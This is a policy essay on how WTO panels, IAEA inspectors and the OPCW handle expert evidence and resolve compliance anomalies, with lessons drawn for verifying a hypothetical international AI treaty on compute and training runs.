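Panels at the World Trade Organization (WTO) consult scientists far more often than the International Court of Justice does. A panel usually consists of three people who know trade law, and a standing Appellate Body used to hear appeals from its rulings. *Experts in WTO Dispute Settlement* (2012), by Gabrielle Marceau, a lawyer at the WTO, and Jennifer Hawkins, counts at least 13 disputes up to May 2012 in which panels used scientific experts. Most of these disputes concerned food safety, pests or disease.

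### The rules

Three sets of rules cover these consultations.

| Rules | Disputes they cover | What a panel may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11.2 of the agreement on food, animal and plant health measures | Food safety, pests and diseases | It should seek advice on scientific or technical issues from experts it chooses in consultation with the parties |
| Article 14.2 of the agreement on technical barriers to trade | Product standards and labels | It may set up a group of technical experts |
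| Article 13 and Appendix 4 of the dispute settlement rules | All WTO disputes | It may seek information from anyone, consult individual experts, or request a report from an expert review group |

An expert review group writes a single report. The panel sets the group's task, both sides comment on a draft, and the final version is "advisory only". Officials of the disputing governments may not serve in the group, and citizens of those countries can normally serve only with both sides' consent. By August 2022 no panel had set up such a group, according to the WTO's index of its case law.

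Panels have preferred to consult individual experts because a group tends to agree on a text that hides its disagreements. Individuals can also keep to their own fields, and Marceau and Hawkins suggest that they cost less and work faster. Panels have been even warier of experts whose conclusions bind them. The WTO's subsidies agreement provides for a permanent group of five experts whose conclusions on prohibited subsidies a panel must accept unchanged, but as of 2012 no panel had asked for the group's opinion.

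A consultation begins with a list of possible experts, usually from an international organisation that works in the field. The parties may suggest others. Candidates disclose their interests, the parties object to any candidates they distrust, and the panel chooses. The panel then consults the parties and draws up questions, which each expert answers in writing. The parties comment on the answers and question the experts at a joint meeting with the panel. The panel can reject the experts' advice, but its report may reproduce the questions, the answers and a transcript of the meeting, so outsiders can see what the experts said.

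WTO panels are supposed to finish within nine months but in practice took about twelve, and Marceau and Hawkins found that consulting experts sometimes doubled the usual timetable.

### The dispute over hormone-treated beef

Some cattle farmers use hormones to make their animals grow faster. The European Union began restricting the practice in 1981 and later banned meat from cattle treated with any of six hormones. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO, and in 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the ban. A WTO member may choose a higher level of safety than international standards provide, but it must base its measures on an assessment of the risk. The European studies showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle.

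The European Union kept the ban after its deadline for compliance passed in May 1999. Arbitrators put the annual harm to American exports at $116.8 million, and the United States imposed duties of 100 per cent on European goods of that value, according to *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, a case summary by the Office of the US Trade Representative. Canada imposed similar duties.

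Meanwhile the European Union commissioned 17 studies. In 2003 it adopted a law that kept a permanent ban on one hormone, oestradiol-17β, and a provisional ban on the other five because it considered the evidence on them incomplete. It argued that it now complied with the 1998 ruling. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept their duties, so in November 2004 the European Union began a case against them.

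Much of the scientific argument was about how oestradiol-17β causes cancer. If it does so only through its effects as a hormone, there should be a dose below which it is harmless, and the traces in beef might well be below that dose. If it also damages DNA, there may be no safe dose. JECFA, an international scientific committee on food additives, had set acceptable daily intakes for the hormone. The European Union called JECFA's data outdated, and its own scientific committee concluded that nobody could set a safe level.

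Finding experts was difficult. International organisations and the parties suggested 71 people, of whom 35 were available and sent in their details. At least one party objected to all but one of these. The panel chose six, including Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, who had both helped write JECFA's assessments. Boisseau had chaired the committee when it evaluated oestradiol-17β in 1999, and Boobis had been one of its two rapporteurs.

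### Why the two experts had to go

The European Union objected that these two scientists would be reviewing criticism of their own work. The panel replied that scientists routinely do this, and that it needed people who knew JECFA's assessments in detail.

In *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), the WTO's Appellate Body sided with the European Union because the panel had asked the two men to evaluate a European assessment that rejected JECFA's. Anyone in that position would be inclined to defend the earlier work. The Appellate Body did not question the men's competence, and it expected experts to hold strong views on their subjects. It also dismissed complaints about Boobis's funding from drug companies, because nothing linked those companies to the hormones.

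When the panel asked what evidence would show that the meat was harmful, Boisseau wanted data proving that JECFA's acceptable intakes were not cautious enough, so he was using the disputed assessment as his standard. Canada argued that JECFA's reports were the joint work of many scientists, but the Appellate Body answered that people who join a consensus tend to identify with it. Boisseau and Boobis also had considerable influence, since they answered 59 and 45 of the panel's 62 questions respectively, while none of the other four experts answered more than 31. The Appellate Body held that consulting the two men had denied the European Union a fair process.

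Canada warned that a rule like this would shrink the pool of experts until panels could not cover every field they needed. The trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn, whom Marceau and Hawkins quote, had complained more broadly in 2002 that the best specialists have usually published their views, so one side or the other objects to them. He said the panel may then end up with people who have never said anything on the subject.

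The ruling does less damage than this suggests, because it allows experts with published opinions. It excludes people who would have to judge criticism of an assessment they helped to make. In a small field that may still be most of the leading specialists, but a panel can ask them to explain what they did and have somebody else judge the criticism. The hormones panel had already sent written questions to JECFA itself, although it thought individual scientists could speak more freely than the committee's staff.

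The timing of the ruling was harder to defend. The European Union objected in early 2006, before the experts had answered any questions, but did not get a final ruling until October 2008, after the panel had relied on them throughout its report. An AI treaty should have someone outside the panel decide such objections before the experts start work.

### Respectable science and correct science

The Appellate Body also found that the panel had misapplied the standard of review, which governs how closely a panel may re-examine a government's decision. The panel should have identified the science behind the European ban and checked that it came from qualified and respected sources, even if it was a minority view. It should then have asked whether the reasoning was objective and coherent, and whether the conclusions justified the ban. The panel's experts were there to help with those checks, and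 it did not matter whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

Instead, the panel had more or less polled its six experts and adopted the majority view, or the one it found best argued. One expert, Dr Cogliano, had told the panel that the science had not proved either side right about a safe dose. Each side was relying on its own assumption about how the hormone works. This did not help a panel looking for the correct answer, but it mattered under the Appellate Body's test because it suggested that the European position had some standing among scientists. The panel should therefore have addressed it. Three other experts agreed that the cancer risk from the residues was too small to calculate. The Appellate Body replied that it was not the panel's job to decide how large the risk was.

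The European Union had asked for an expert review group, but the panel refused and consulted experts individually. The EU later called that refusal "disastrous" because the experts contradicted one another. However, a joint report from a review group might have left out the minority opinions that helped the EU on appeal.

There is a good case for this restraint. Governments answer to their citizens for food safety, and three trade specialists are badly placed to settle a question in cancer biology. But a government that wants to protect its farmers can often find a respectable scientist to support a ban. The requirement of coherent reasoning offers some protection against this. The European Union lost its case in 1998 because its studies did not address the residues in meat.

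The Appellate Body overturned the panel's findings against the European Union's revised ban, but the facts were too disputed for it to decide whether the ban was lawful. It recommended another round of proceedings. In May 2009, after more than a decade of litigation, the United States and the European Union made a deal instead. The European Union gave more duty-free access to beef raised without the hormones, and the United States kept its duties on a shorter list of goods. The ban was still in force in January 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017).

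### Two panels that asked too much of their experts

In *Australia – Apples*, a dispute over Australia's restrictions on apples from New Zealand, the panel asked its experts whether a milder rule, admitting only mature apples without symptoms of disease, would achieve the level of protection that Australia had chosen. The Appellate Body had reservations about this question. According to the WTO's index, experts could estimate how much risk the milder rule would leave, but whether that risk was low enough was a legal question for the panel.

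In *Japan – Agricultural Products II*, the panel's experts suggested an alternative to Japan's import rules that the United States, the complaining party, had never proposed. The panel relied on this suggestion to rule against Japan. The Appellate Body reversed the finding because a panel may use experts to help it understand the arguments before it, but not to make one side's case.

The rule in the apples dispute would work well for AI. Experts could report how often State B's model helped novices complete a laboratory task, and leave the panel to decide whether this was "substantial help". The rule from the Japanese case would fit less well. An expert examining the logs of State A's declared training run might find traces of a second run that nobody has alleged. A trade panel could not rule against State A on a claim its rival never made. An AI treaty should at least require the expert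 to report the discovery, and give State A time to answer before anyone rules on it.

### Justifying a rule and finding a hidden fact

Trade panels mostly judge whether a government had good enough reasons for a published rule. The European Union's ban was public, and the panel could read the EU's scientific opinions. In State A's case, the parties would disagree about what happened inside a data centre, and the accused state would hold most of the evidence.

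The WTO's standard of review would be a poor guide there. State A would probably pass the test that the Appellate Body set for the beef ban, because its arithmetic is coherent and respectable engineers could find its declaration plausible. But the same hardware figures also fit a longer, illegal run, and the panel would have to find out which run took place.

In the beef dispute, deference favoured the more cautious government, and if the European scientists were wrong, the main harm was lost trade. Under an AI treaty, deferring to State B's view that its model is harmless would instead favour the government taking the risk.

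The trade standard might still suit a more modest obligation. A treaty could require each state to test its own models by a sound method and act on the results, without letting outsiders repeat the tests. A panel could then check whether State B's tests were scientifically respectable and supported its conclusion. States might accept this more readily than they would accept foreign testers. But this arrangement would reassure their rivals less, because State B could choose whichever respectable test gave its model the most favorable result.

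Trade panels have some power to uncover facts. Governments must answer their requests for information, and a panel may draw conclusions from a refusal. In a dispute over aircraft subsidies, the Appellate Body faulted a panel for not seeking information that the complaining side had tried and failed to obtain. But a panel still depends on the accused government to hand over the right documents. An AI panel would need inspectors, or records that inspectors had collected earlier.

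The ruling on Boisseau and Boobis would be easier to apply to an AI treaty. If State B's rival relies on a test designed by a group of AI institutes, and State B says the test is flawed, the designers should explain the test but not decide whether State B is right. AI is a young field in which many specialists have worked for the leading developers, so the treaty would also need wider rules on conflicts of interest.

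### An appeals court without judges

The Appellate Body can no longer correct a panel's mistakes. It needs three members to hear a case and has had too few since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. All seven seats are now empty. The United States accuses the body of judicial overreach and procedural failings, according to RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*.

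In June 2026 the United States blocked, for the 98th time, a proposal by 130 members to fill the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body (Kanth, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*, 2026). It has since blocked the proposal for the 100th time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). The Brazilian ambassador who chairs the WTO's dispute settlement meetings said in May that he intended to resume talks on reform (Kanth, *DSB chair moves to restart DSS reform talks*, 2026).

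Governments still bring cases to the WTO. In late November, Brazil requested a panel on additional American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). But a losing government can keep a panel's ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The United States did this in February 2026 after a panel ruled on its clean-energy tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

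Even if a panel chose its experts carefully, a scientific finding can be lost in the same way if it has legal force only as part of a ruling that the loser can suspend. An AI treaty could require the experts' report to be published and treated as valid while an appeal is pending. It could also keep judges in office until their successors arrive, or let an outside authority appoint the successors after a deadline. The most powerful states might resist such rules, since they may be willing to join partly because they can block appointments.

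## How do nuclear inspectors resolve an anomaly before anyone is accused?

A trade panel starts only after one government has complained about another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, often starts by asking a state to explain a discrepancy in the figures. A satisfactory explanation can end the matter in private. VCDNP (2022), a study from a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of states that had broken their agreements with the IAEA.

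### From a mismatch to a ruling

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and sign a safeguards agreement that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check. Iran's agreement, which the IAEA published as *Agreement between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, has been in force since 1974. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count, weigh and sample it. They use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves it while they are away.

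Suppose a plant's records list 40 drums of uranium and an inspector finds 39. The IAEA's secretariat would first ask for an explanation, since a clerk may have recorded a shipment late. If the answer did not fit the records, its staff would ask for more documents, visit other buildings and take samples. They treat a broken seal with similar caution. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a broken seal does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and inspectors ultimately resolve the anomaly by verifying the material itself.

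The early exchanges are mostly confidential. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement forbids the Agency from publishing what it learns, though it may give necessary details to its Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states. An operator can therefore admit an embarrassing mistake without much publicity.

If the secretariat cannot resolve a serious anomaly, its head, the Director General, reports it to the Board. Article XII.C of the Agency's Statute, its founding treaty, requires inspectors to report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that a state has broken its obligations, it must tell all the Agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls this process automatic in theory, but points out that the Statute does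 not define non-compliance. The Board is also a political body. The secretariat can report that a drum is missing and that the state's explanation is not credible, but only the Board can rule that the state broke its agreement.

### How much can go missing before the alarm sounds?

Inspectors cannot count drums at a plant that dissolves, heats or blends its material. They divide it into accounting areas and calculate a balance for each one between two stocktakings:

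unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel might start the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receive 500, ship 480 and end with 113, leaving 7 kilograms unaccounted for. The Agency treats about 8 kilograms as enough for a possible bomb.

The apparent loss of 7 kilograms may be measurement error, since every measurement in the sum has some. The Agency's glossary gives an expected error for this kind of plant of 1 per cent (one standard deviation), or 5 kilograms on 500 kilograms. Even if nobody had taken anything, about one balance in twelve would show a loss of 7 kilograms or more.

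The inspectors therefore need an alarm level, a discrepancy above which they investigate. The levels in this table are illustrative.

| Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm if nothing is missing | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 16% | 73% |
| 10 kg | 2.3% | 34% |
| 15 kg | 0.1% | 8% |

No alarm level solves the problem, because a low one would have inspectors questioning honest operators every few years and a high one would usually miss the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium. Better measurement helps much more. The expected error at a uranium enrichment plant is only 0.2 per cent. If plutonium could be measured that accurately, an alarm set at 3 kilograms would almost never go off by mistake and would almost always catch a loss of 8 kilograms. Where the error is large, the Agency depends more on seals, cameras and inspectors who are present during the work.

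In February 2025, the amount of unaccounted-for material at a uranium plant in Capenhurst, Britain, exceeded the action level, according to *Capenhurst Works (UUK)* (2026), a summary by the national regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR inspectors therefore watched the company's next stocktaking that October. They found three minor shortfalls in its procedures, judged its records adequate and took no formal action. The summary does not explain the original discrepancy, so the case shows only that a discrepancy can lead to a check of the accounts without an accusation.

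### A balance for chips

An AI treaty could use a similar sum for each data centre:

unaccounted-for chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours declared

The declaration would cover training, serving customers, repairs and idle time. State A's 4,096 chips provide about 2.95 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If State A declared 2.88 million, about 69,000 chip-hours would be unaccounted for. At 40 per cent utilisation, that would allow about 9.9 × 10²² FLOP of hidden training, roughly a tenth of the 10²⁴ limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

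If inspectors can measure the site's use with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the discrepancy would be unremarkable. An alarm set at three standard deviations would sound at about 177,000 chip-hours, enough to reach a quarter of the limit. A developer that hid that much every month would reach the limit in four months. If the measurement errors were random, inspectors who added the months together would probably notice, but a meter that always overstated idle time could hide the training indefinitely.

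The calculation is much less useful at a larger site. With 100,000 chips, the same 2 per cent would be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, twice the limit. Nuclear inspectors partly solve this problem by matching the size of each accounting area to the accuracy of its balance. AI inspectors could likewise keep separate accounts for groups of a few thousand chips, although a developer might spread a hidden run thinly across the groups.

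The comparison fails in a more basic way, because computing leaves behind no material to measure. If a camera in a uranium store breaks, inspectors can measure the uranium again, but they can't go back and measure last month's chip-hours. A chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that sat idle. The "closing stock" in an AI balance would consist entirely of records, so a gap in them might be permanent. The trained model would survive, but its developer could copy it onto a few disks and delete the original.

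The chips themselves are a better match for uranium. Inspectors could add a state's purchases to its opening stock, subtract sales and scrapped chips, and compare the result with a count of the chips it holds. This would help with one of the two tasks that Baker and colleagues distinguish, making sure that a state has no hidden data centres. Inspectors would still need meters, logs and reruns for the other task, which is to account for how the known data centres are used.

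### Two early investigations

In 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had not declared making any. Either Iran had enriched uranium secretly, or the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment, as Iran said. The inspectors could not tell which from the Iranian samples alone. Pakistan, where the equipment came from, eventually supplied components for comparison, and in 2005 the IAEA concluded that the results tended to support Iran's account of most of the contamination.

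Patient inquiry worked here, because an immediate accusation based on the particles would probably have been wrong. It also depended on help from a third country that was reluctant to discuss its exports. An AI inspectorate might need similar help from a chip manufacturer, whose sales records could show whether State A had bought more chips than it declared.

The Board still found Iran in non-compliance that same month, over other nuclear work it had concealed. In 2007 Iran and the Agency agreed on a plan for the remaining questions, and the Agency essentially resolved most of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Questions about possible weapons work continued until December 2015, when the Director General issued a final assessment and the Board closed the item.

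In North Korea, sampling had the opposite result. The government told the Agency in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, which purification removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was purified. The Agency's samples pointed to several separations. North Korea could not explain this and refused to let inspectors visit two sites that might have held waste from these separations. The Board ruled against North Korea in April 1993, less than a year after the first inspections.

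The samples showed that North Korea's declared history was wrong, but inspectors needed access to the waste to work out how much plutonium it had made. The IAEA later cited North Korea and Iraq's secret weapons programme as proof that inspectors had to look for undeclared material as well as check what a state declared. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

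### The uranium traces that Iran did not explain

In 2019 and 2020 inspectors sampled three undeclared sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at each, according to the IAEA (2025). They did not try to visit a fourth, Lavisan-Shian, because clearing and levelling had left nothing worth sampling. The secretariat then spent almost six years asking Iran for explanations.

*Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) summarises the secretariat's conclusions. Iran replied in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

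| Site | Secretariat's assessment | Iran's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Iran used uranium metal in 2003 to make neutron sources, a part that starts a bomb's chain reaction | The Agency closed this matter in 2004, and the city cleared the land for a road |
| Marivan | Iran tested explosive systems for a bomb in 2003 | The explosions disposed of old munitions, and the photographs used as evidence are unreliable |
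| Varamin | Iran ran a small uranium conversion plant until 2003 | The site produced sodium sulphate, and saboteurs probably left the particles |
| Turquzabad | Iran stored equipment or nuclear material there from 2009 to 2018 | It was a scrap and warehouse district, and sabotage is the likeliest explanation |

The secretariat also could not account for some of the roughly 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal that Iran had produced in laboratory experiments between 1995 and 2000. Iran denied that any was missing, arguing that the material had been under the Agency's seal since 2003. But the seal could show only that nobody had removed material since then, and the experiments had ended three years earlier.

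On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found, in its resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that Iran's failure to cooperate fully since 2019 was itself non-compliance. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Citing Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, the Board added that the Agency was "not able to verify" that no material had gone to weapons, a weaker conclusion than a finding that some had. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could also define a refusal to cooperate as a violation. This would keep State A from winning simply by withholding its logs, although inspectors would have to limit their requests to records the treaty entitled them to see.

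The Board put off the required report to the Security Council to give Iran more time. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in. The inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites since.

The Board adopted another resolution criticising Iran in November 2025, and Iran then cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A new war began in February 2026. In June the Board complained that the Agency had been unable to verify Iran's declared uranium for a year, but it again stopped short of reporting Iran (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). The Western sponsors of the next resolution listed these delays and argued that the Board had a legal duty to act (UK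 government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The Board finally voted to report Iran in September, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against.

By then, Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was a more urgent problem than the old particles. Some of it was close to weapons grade, and inspectors had regularly verified the stock before the bombing. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that the stock was still unaccounted for and that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The Agency also does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

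Iran blames the attacks for the loss of monitoring. It told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador said that holding Iran responsible for the loss reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state media outlet Press TV. The bombing explains why inspectors lost track of the uranium in June 2025, but it explains their continued absence less well, since the Director General has said that no technical obstacle prevents a visit.

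### What patience gains and costs

Asking questions privately protects innocent states from public accusations that are hard to withdraw, such as the American charge of a "likely violation" of the nuclear test limit. It also produces better evidence. When the Board ruled on Iran in 2025, it could compare Iran's answers with the results of the secretariat's sampling. Because the secretariat does not rule on compliance, a government can oppose punishing Iran without disputing what the laboratories found.

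The main drawback is that the process takes time, which a guilty state can use to hide what it did. Albright and colleagues write that Iran cleared the Marivan site between 2019 and 2021, after the Agency had asked to visit, and demolished a control bunker that inspectors had not managed to enter. Iran says scrap-metal scavengers demolished an abandoned building there. The Agency also obtained evidence that Iran had acquired confidential documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask.

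Uranium particles survived the clearing of Marivan, but State A could erase a training log in seconds. An AI inspectorate should therefore secure copies of the logs, checkpoints and meter readings before it asks any questions. It should also set a deadline for the answer and report to the treaty's members if none arrives. State A's disputed run took only ten days, so a six-year inquiry would do little to address concerns about the model.

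It can also be hard to tell when a question is closed. Iran complains that the Agency reopened matters that the Board had closed in 2015. The secretariat described the questions about Lavisan-Shian and Marivan as "no longer outstanding" but not "resolved", which does little to reassure an accused state. An AI treaty could let inspectors reopen a case only if they had new evidence, and require them to tell the state what that evidence was.

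Iran's most serious complaint is that the secretariat relied on documents and photographs from Israel, which has attacked Iran's nuclear sites and, Iran says, assassinated its scientists. A rival has a motive to forge such material, or to pass on only the parts that look bad. This objection is weaker for the particles found at Turquzabad, because they came from the Agency's own samples, regardless of who told it where to look, and Iran accepts that they need explaining. The account of explosive tests at Marivan is more open to challenge, because it seems to depend more on photographs that Iran calls inauthentic. If State A's rival sent an AI inspectorate a tip about a hidden run, inspectors could use the tip to choose which meters to read, and base their finding on the readings.

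## Why do some chemical weapons findings remain disputed?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons. Like the nuclear inspectors, it depends on samples, and it has strict rules to make its laboratory results credible. Governments have still argued for years over its findings about an attack on the Syrian city of Douma in 2018. Most of the argument is about what the results imply rather than the chemistry.

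### From the site to the laboratory

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state's representatives normally take the samples while inspectors watch. Inspectors analyse the samples on site where possible. If they send samples elsewhere, at least two designated laboratories must test them. The OPCW designates laboratories after testing their ability to analyse prepared samples. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions, giving one to the inspected state, using two on site and setting aside five for outside laboratories. A state that distrusts the result can therefore test its own portion.

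The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a rehearsal of a sample's whole journey to the OPCW's laboratory. A Singapore laboratory prepared the sample, and the exercise leader split it and sealed the vials. The vials went by cargo plane to Luxembourg and then by road, with an escort, to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands. Staff there checked the seals and weighed the vials to see whether anyone had removed liquid.

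They then packed three identical-looking vials for each of three laboratories, in Britain, South Africa and the United States. One vial held the real sample, one held a control sample containing a known chemical, and one held a blank without any banned substance. Missing the chemical in the control would have shown that a laboratory's methods were not good enough, and finding a banned substance in the blank would have revealed contamination or a mistake.

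All three laboratories got the control and the blank right, and all found the same treaty-listed chemical in the real sample. One also found a second after concentrating the sample heavily. During transport, bad weather held one container overnight in an English port, and a missing airport clearance delayed another by three days. The custody record, which shows who held a container at each stage, has to cover such delays because an accused state would ask about them first.

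### How laboratories qualify

The OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) sets out the marking rules. A laboratory has 15 days to report and should identify each chemical by at least two techniques. It gains a point for each correct identification and loses one for each chemical it misses. If it reports a chemical that was not in the samples, it fails the whole test. Such a strict penalty makes sense for results that could support an accusation against a government.

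In the test that ended in March 2026, laboratories had to find seven chemicals. The OPCW (2026) gave an A to 12 of the 25 regular participants, a B to eight, a C to three and a D to two. Hungary's military laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because its data did not adequately support any of them.

To qualify for designation, a laboratory needs an A in each of its last three tests, or two As and a B. It must also hold a recognised quality accreditation and normally take a test every year. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), 29 laboratories in 24 countries were designated in March 2026, but four of the laboratories were suspended and could not receive real samples. The OPCW runs a separate scheme for biomedical samples, such as blood.

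Laboratories in the United States, Russia, China and Iran all earned As in the latest test, so no bloc can claim that only its own chemists are competent. But the OPCW does not disclose which laboratories work on which case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. This secrecy may protect the chemists from pressure, though it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the choice of laboratories was balanced.

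Using two laboratories protects well against mistakes by either one. If each wrongly reported a chemical once in 50 samples, and their errors were independent, both would do so on the same sample only once in 2,500. But if someone contaminated the sample with the chemical before the inspectors arrived, both laboratories would correctly report finding it.

### Three laboratories and the Iraqi warheads

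A dispute from 1998 shows what can happen when laboratories do not test the same thing. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission had to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical weapons. Iraq admitted making VX, a nerve agent, but denied loading it into missiles. It had blown up and buried 45 special warheads, and said that 25 had held biological agents and the other 20 only alcohols. The commission dug up fragments and sent samples to laboratories, which looked for the substances that VX leaves behind as it breaks down.

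The results below come from the United Nations' *Letter Dated 26 October 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), except for the count of 11, which appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gulf Widens Between Iraq & UN as VX Tests Suggest Iraqi Duplicity* (1998).

| Laboratory | Fragments sampled | Traces of nerve agent | Traces of a decontaminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first round | 46 | VX breakdown products in 11 samples | None |
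| United States, second round | 43 different ones | None | In five samples |
| France | From a further 40 | One possible breakdown product | Yes |
| Switzerland | From a further 40 | None | Yes |

Richard Butler, who led the commission, called the first result "utterly unambiguous", according to the Acronym Institute. Iraq called it a fabrication by American scientists. A year earlier, Iraq had accepted the same laboratory's work when tests at a dump site supported its account of how it had disposed of VX.

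The French and Swiss results cast less doubt on the American one than they seemed to, because most of their fragments were new. A clean fragment in Switzerland could not show that the Americans had been wrong about a different one. Chance is also unlikely to explain why the Americans found traces in their first round of testing but none in their second. If the 43 fragments in the second round had been as likely to carry traces as the 46 in the first, the odds of finding none would have been less than 1 in 100,000. But that calculation treats every fragment as independent, and the traces may have come from only a few warheads.

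In October 1998, 21 experts from seven countries, including Russia and China, met in New York to compare the results. The American chemists had rechecked their work and found no cross-contamination. The French chemists could no longer confirm two of their earlier findings, and said their one possible nerve-agent trace might have come from a detergent. The Americans knew of no commercial product that would leave such a trace. The experts had no obvious explanation for the unidentified compounds that were on the later fragments but not on the first batch.

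The experts nevertheless agreed unanimously that all three laboratories' data were valid and that the VX traces conflicted with Iraq's declaration. They recommended asking Iraq to explain the origin and history of the fragments, and then the traces. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Concludes Iraq Lied About Nerve Gas Arsenal* reported that the panel had found Iraq lied, though the experts had not used those words. Other media speculated that Iraq had added the unidentified compounds to hide the VX. On 31 October Iraq stopped all dealings with the commission in a wider dispute over sanctions and inspections, which left little prospect of an explanation.

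If the commission had split each sample between two laboratories from the start, it would have known whether they could reproduce each other's results, but it would still have needed to know what had happened to the metal before anyone sampled it.

### What the OPCW concluded about Douma

On 7 April 2018, more than 40 people reportedly died in Douma, a city near Damascus that Syrian government forces were trying to retake. Western governments blamed those forces for a chemical attack and bombed Syrian sites in response. Syria denied that a chemical attack had taken place.

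The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had authority to establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not to identify who had used it. Its inspectors could not visit the site until about two weeks after the attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*. They took samples, interviewed witnesses and consulted specialists in toxicology and ballistics. In March 2019 the mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. This standard of proof is common in international inquiries. The chemical contained reactive chlorine and was probably chlorine gas. The mission found no nerve agent, and described two yellow gas cylinders at the scene as a possible source of the chemical.

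A second body, the Investigation and Identification Team, had authority to name those responsible. In its January 2023 report (OPCW, 2023), the team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders. One broke open on the roof of an apartment building and released chlorine that killed 43 people, all of whom the team could name. The other crashed through a roof nearby and leaked slowly, mildly affecting the first people to arrive.

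The team reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. It also used satellite images, models of how the gas spread, and trials in which specialists dropped cylinders. Syria never let the team visit the site. The team could not formally rule that Syria had broken the treaty, because that decision belongs to the OPCW's member states.

The two conclusions depend on laboratory work to different degrees. Tests of wood and concrete could provide much of the evidence that chlorine had been present, but they could not identify a helicopter. For the 2023 finding, investigators also had to link the gas to the cylinders, the cylinders to an aircraft, and the aircraft to the people who controlled it.

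### Chemistry, inference and authority

Two months later, Syria's ambassador set out his government's objections in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Milad Atieh* (Atieh, 2023). According to The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma*, Russia had already rejected the 2019 report and said Syrian rescue volunteers staged the attack.

| Objection | What it disputes | The investigators' position |
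|---|---|---|
| Nobody can establish the chlorine concentration from samples taken two weeks later | Chemistry | The samples were sufficient in combination with other evidence |
| The reports do not show where samples came from or who held them | Chemistry | The team followed OPCW custody rules and added to them where needed |
| The first mission could not link the deaths to a specific chemical | Inference | Gas models, toxicologists and witnesses point to chlorine |
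| The cylinders and the rooms had too little damage for a fall from the air | Inference | Simulations and drop trials support a fall |
| Rescue workers or rebels staged the scene | Inference | The team pursued this and found no concrete information to support it |
| The treaty does not allow a team that assigns blame | Authority | Member states created it under their power to review compliance |

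Some of Syria's arguments rely on the laboratory results. Chemists found traces of substances used to make TNT in concrete from the edge of one roof hole, and Atieh called this conclusive evidence that an ordinary munition had made the hole earlier. But in a bombed city, explosive residue cannot show when a hole was made or that an explosion made it. The first mission could not link the deaths to a specific chemical, and Atieh took this as proof that chlorine had not caused them, although the mission had left the cause open.

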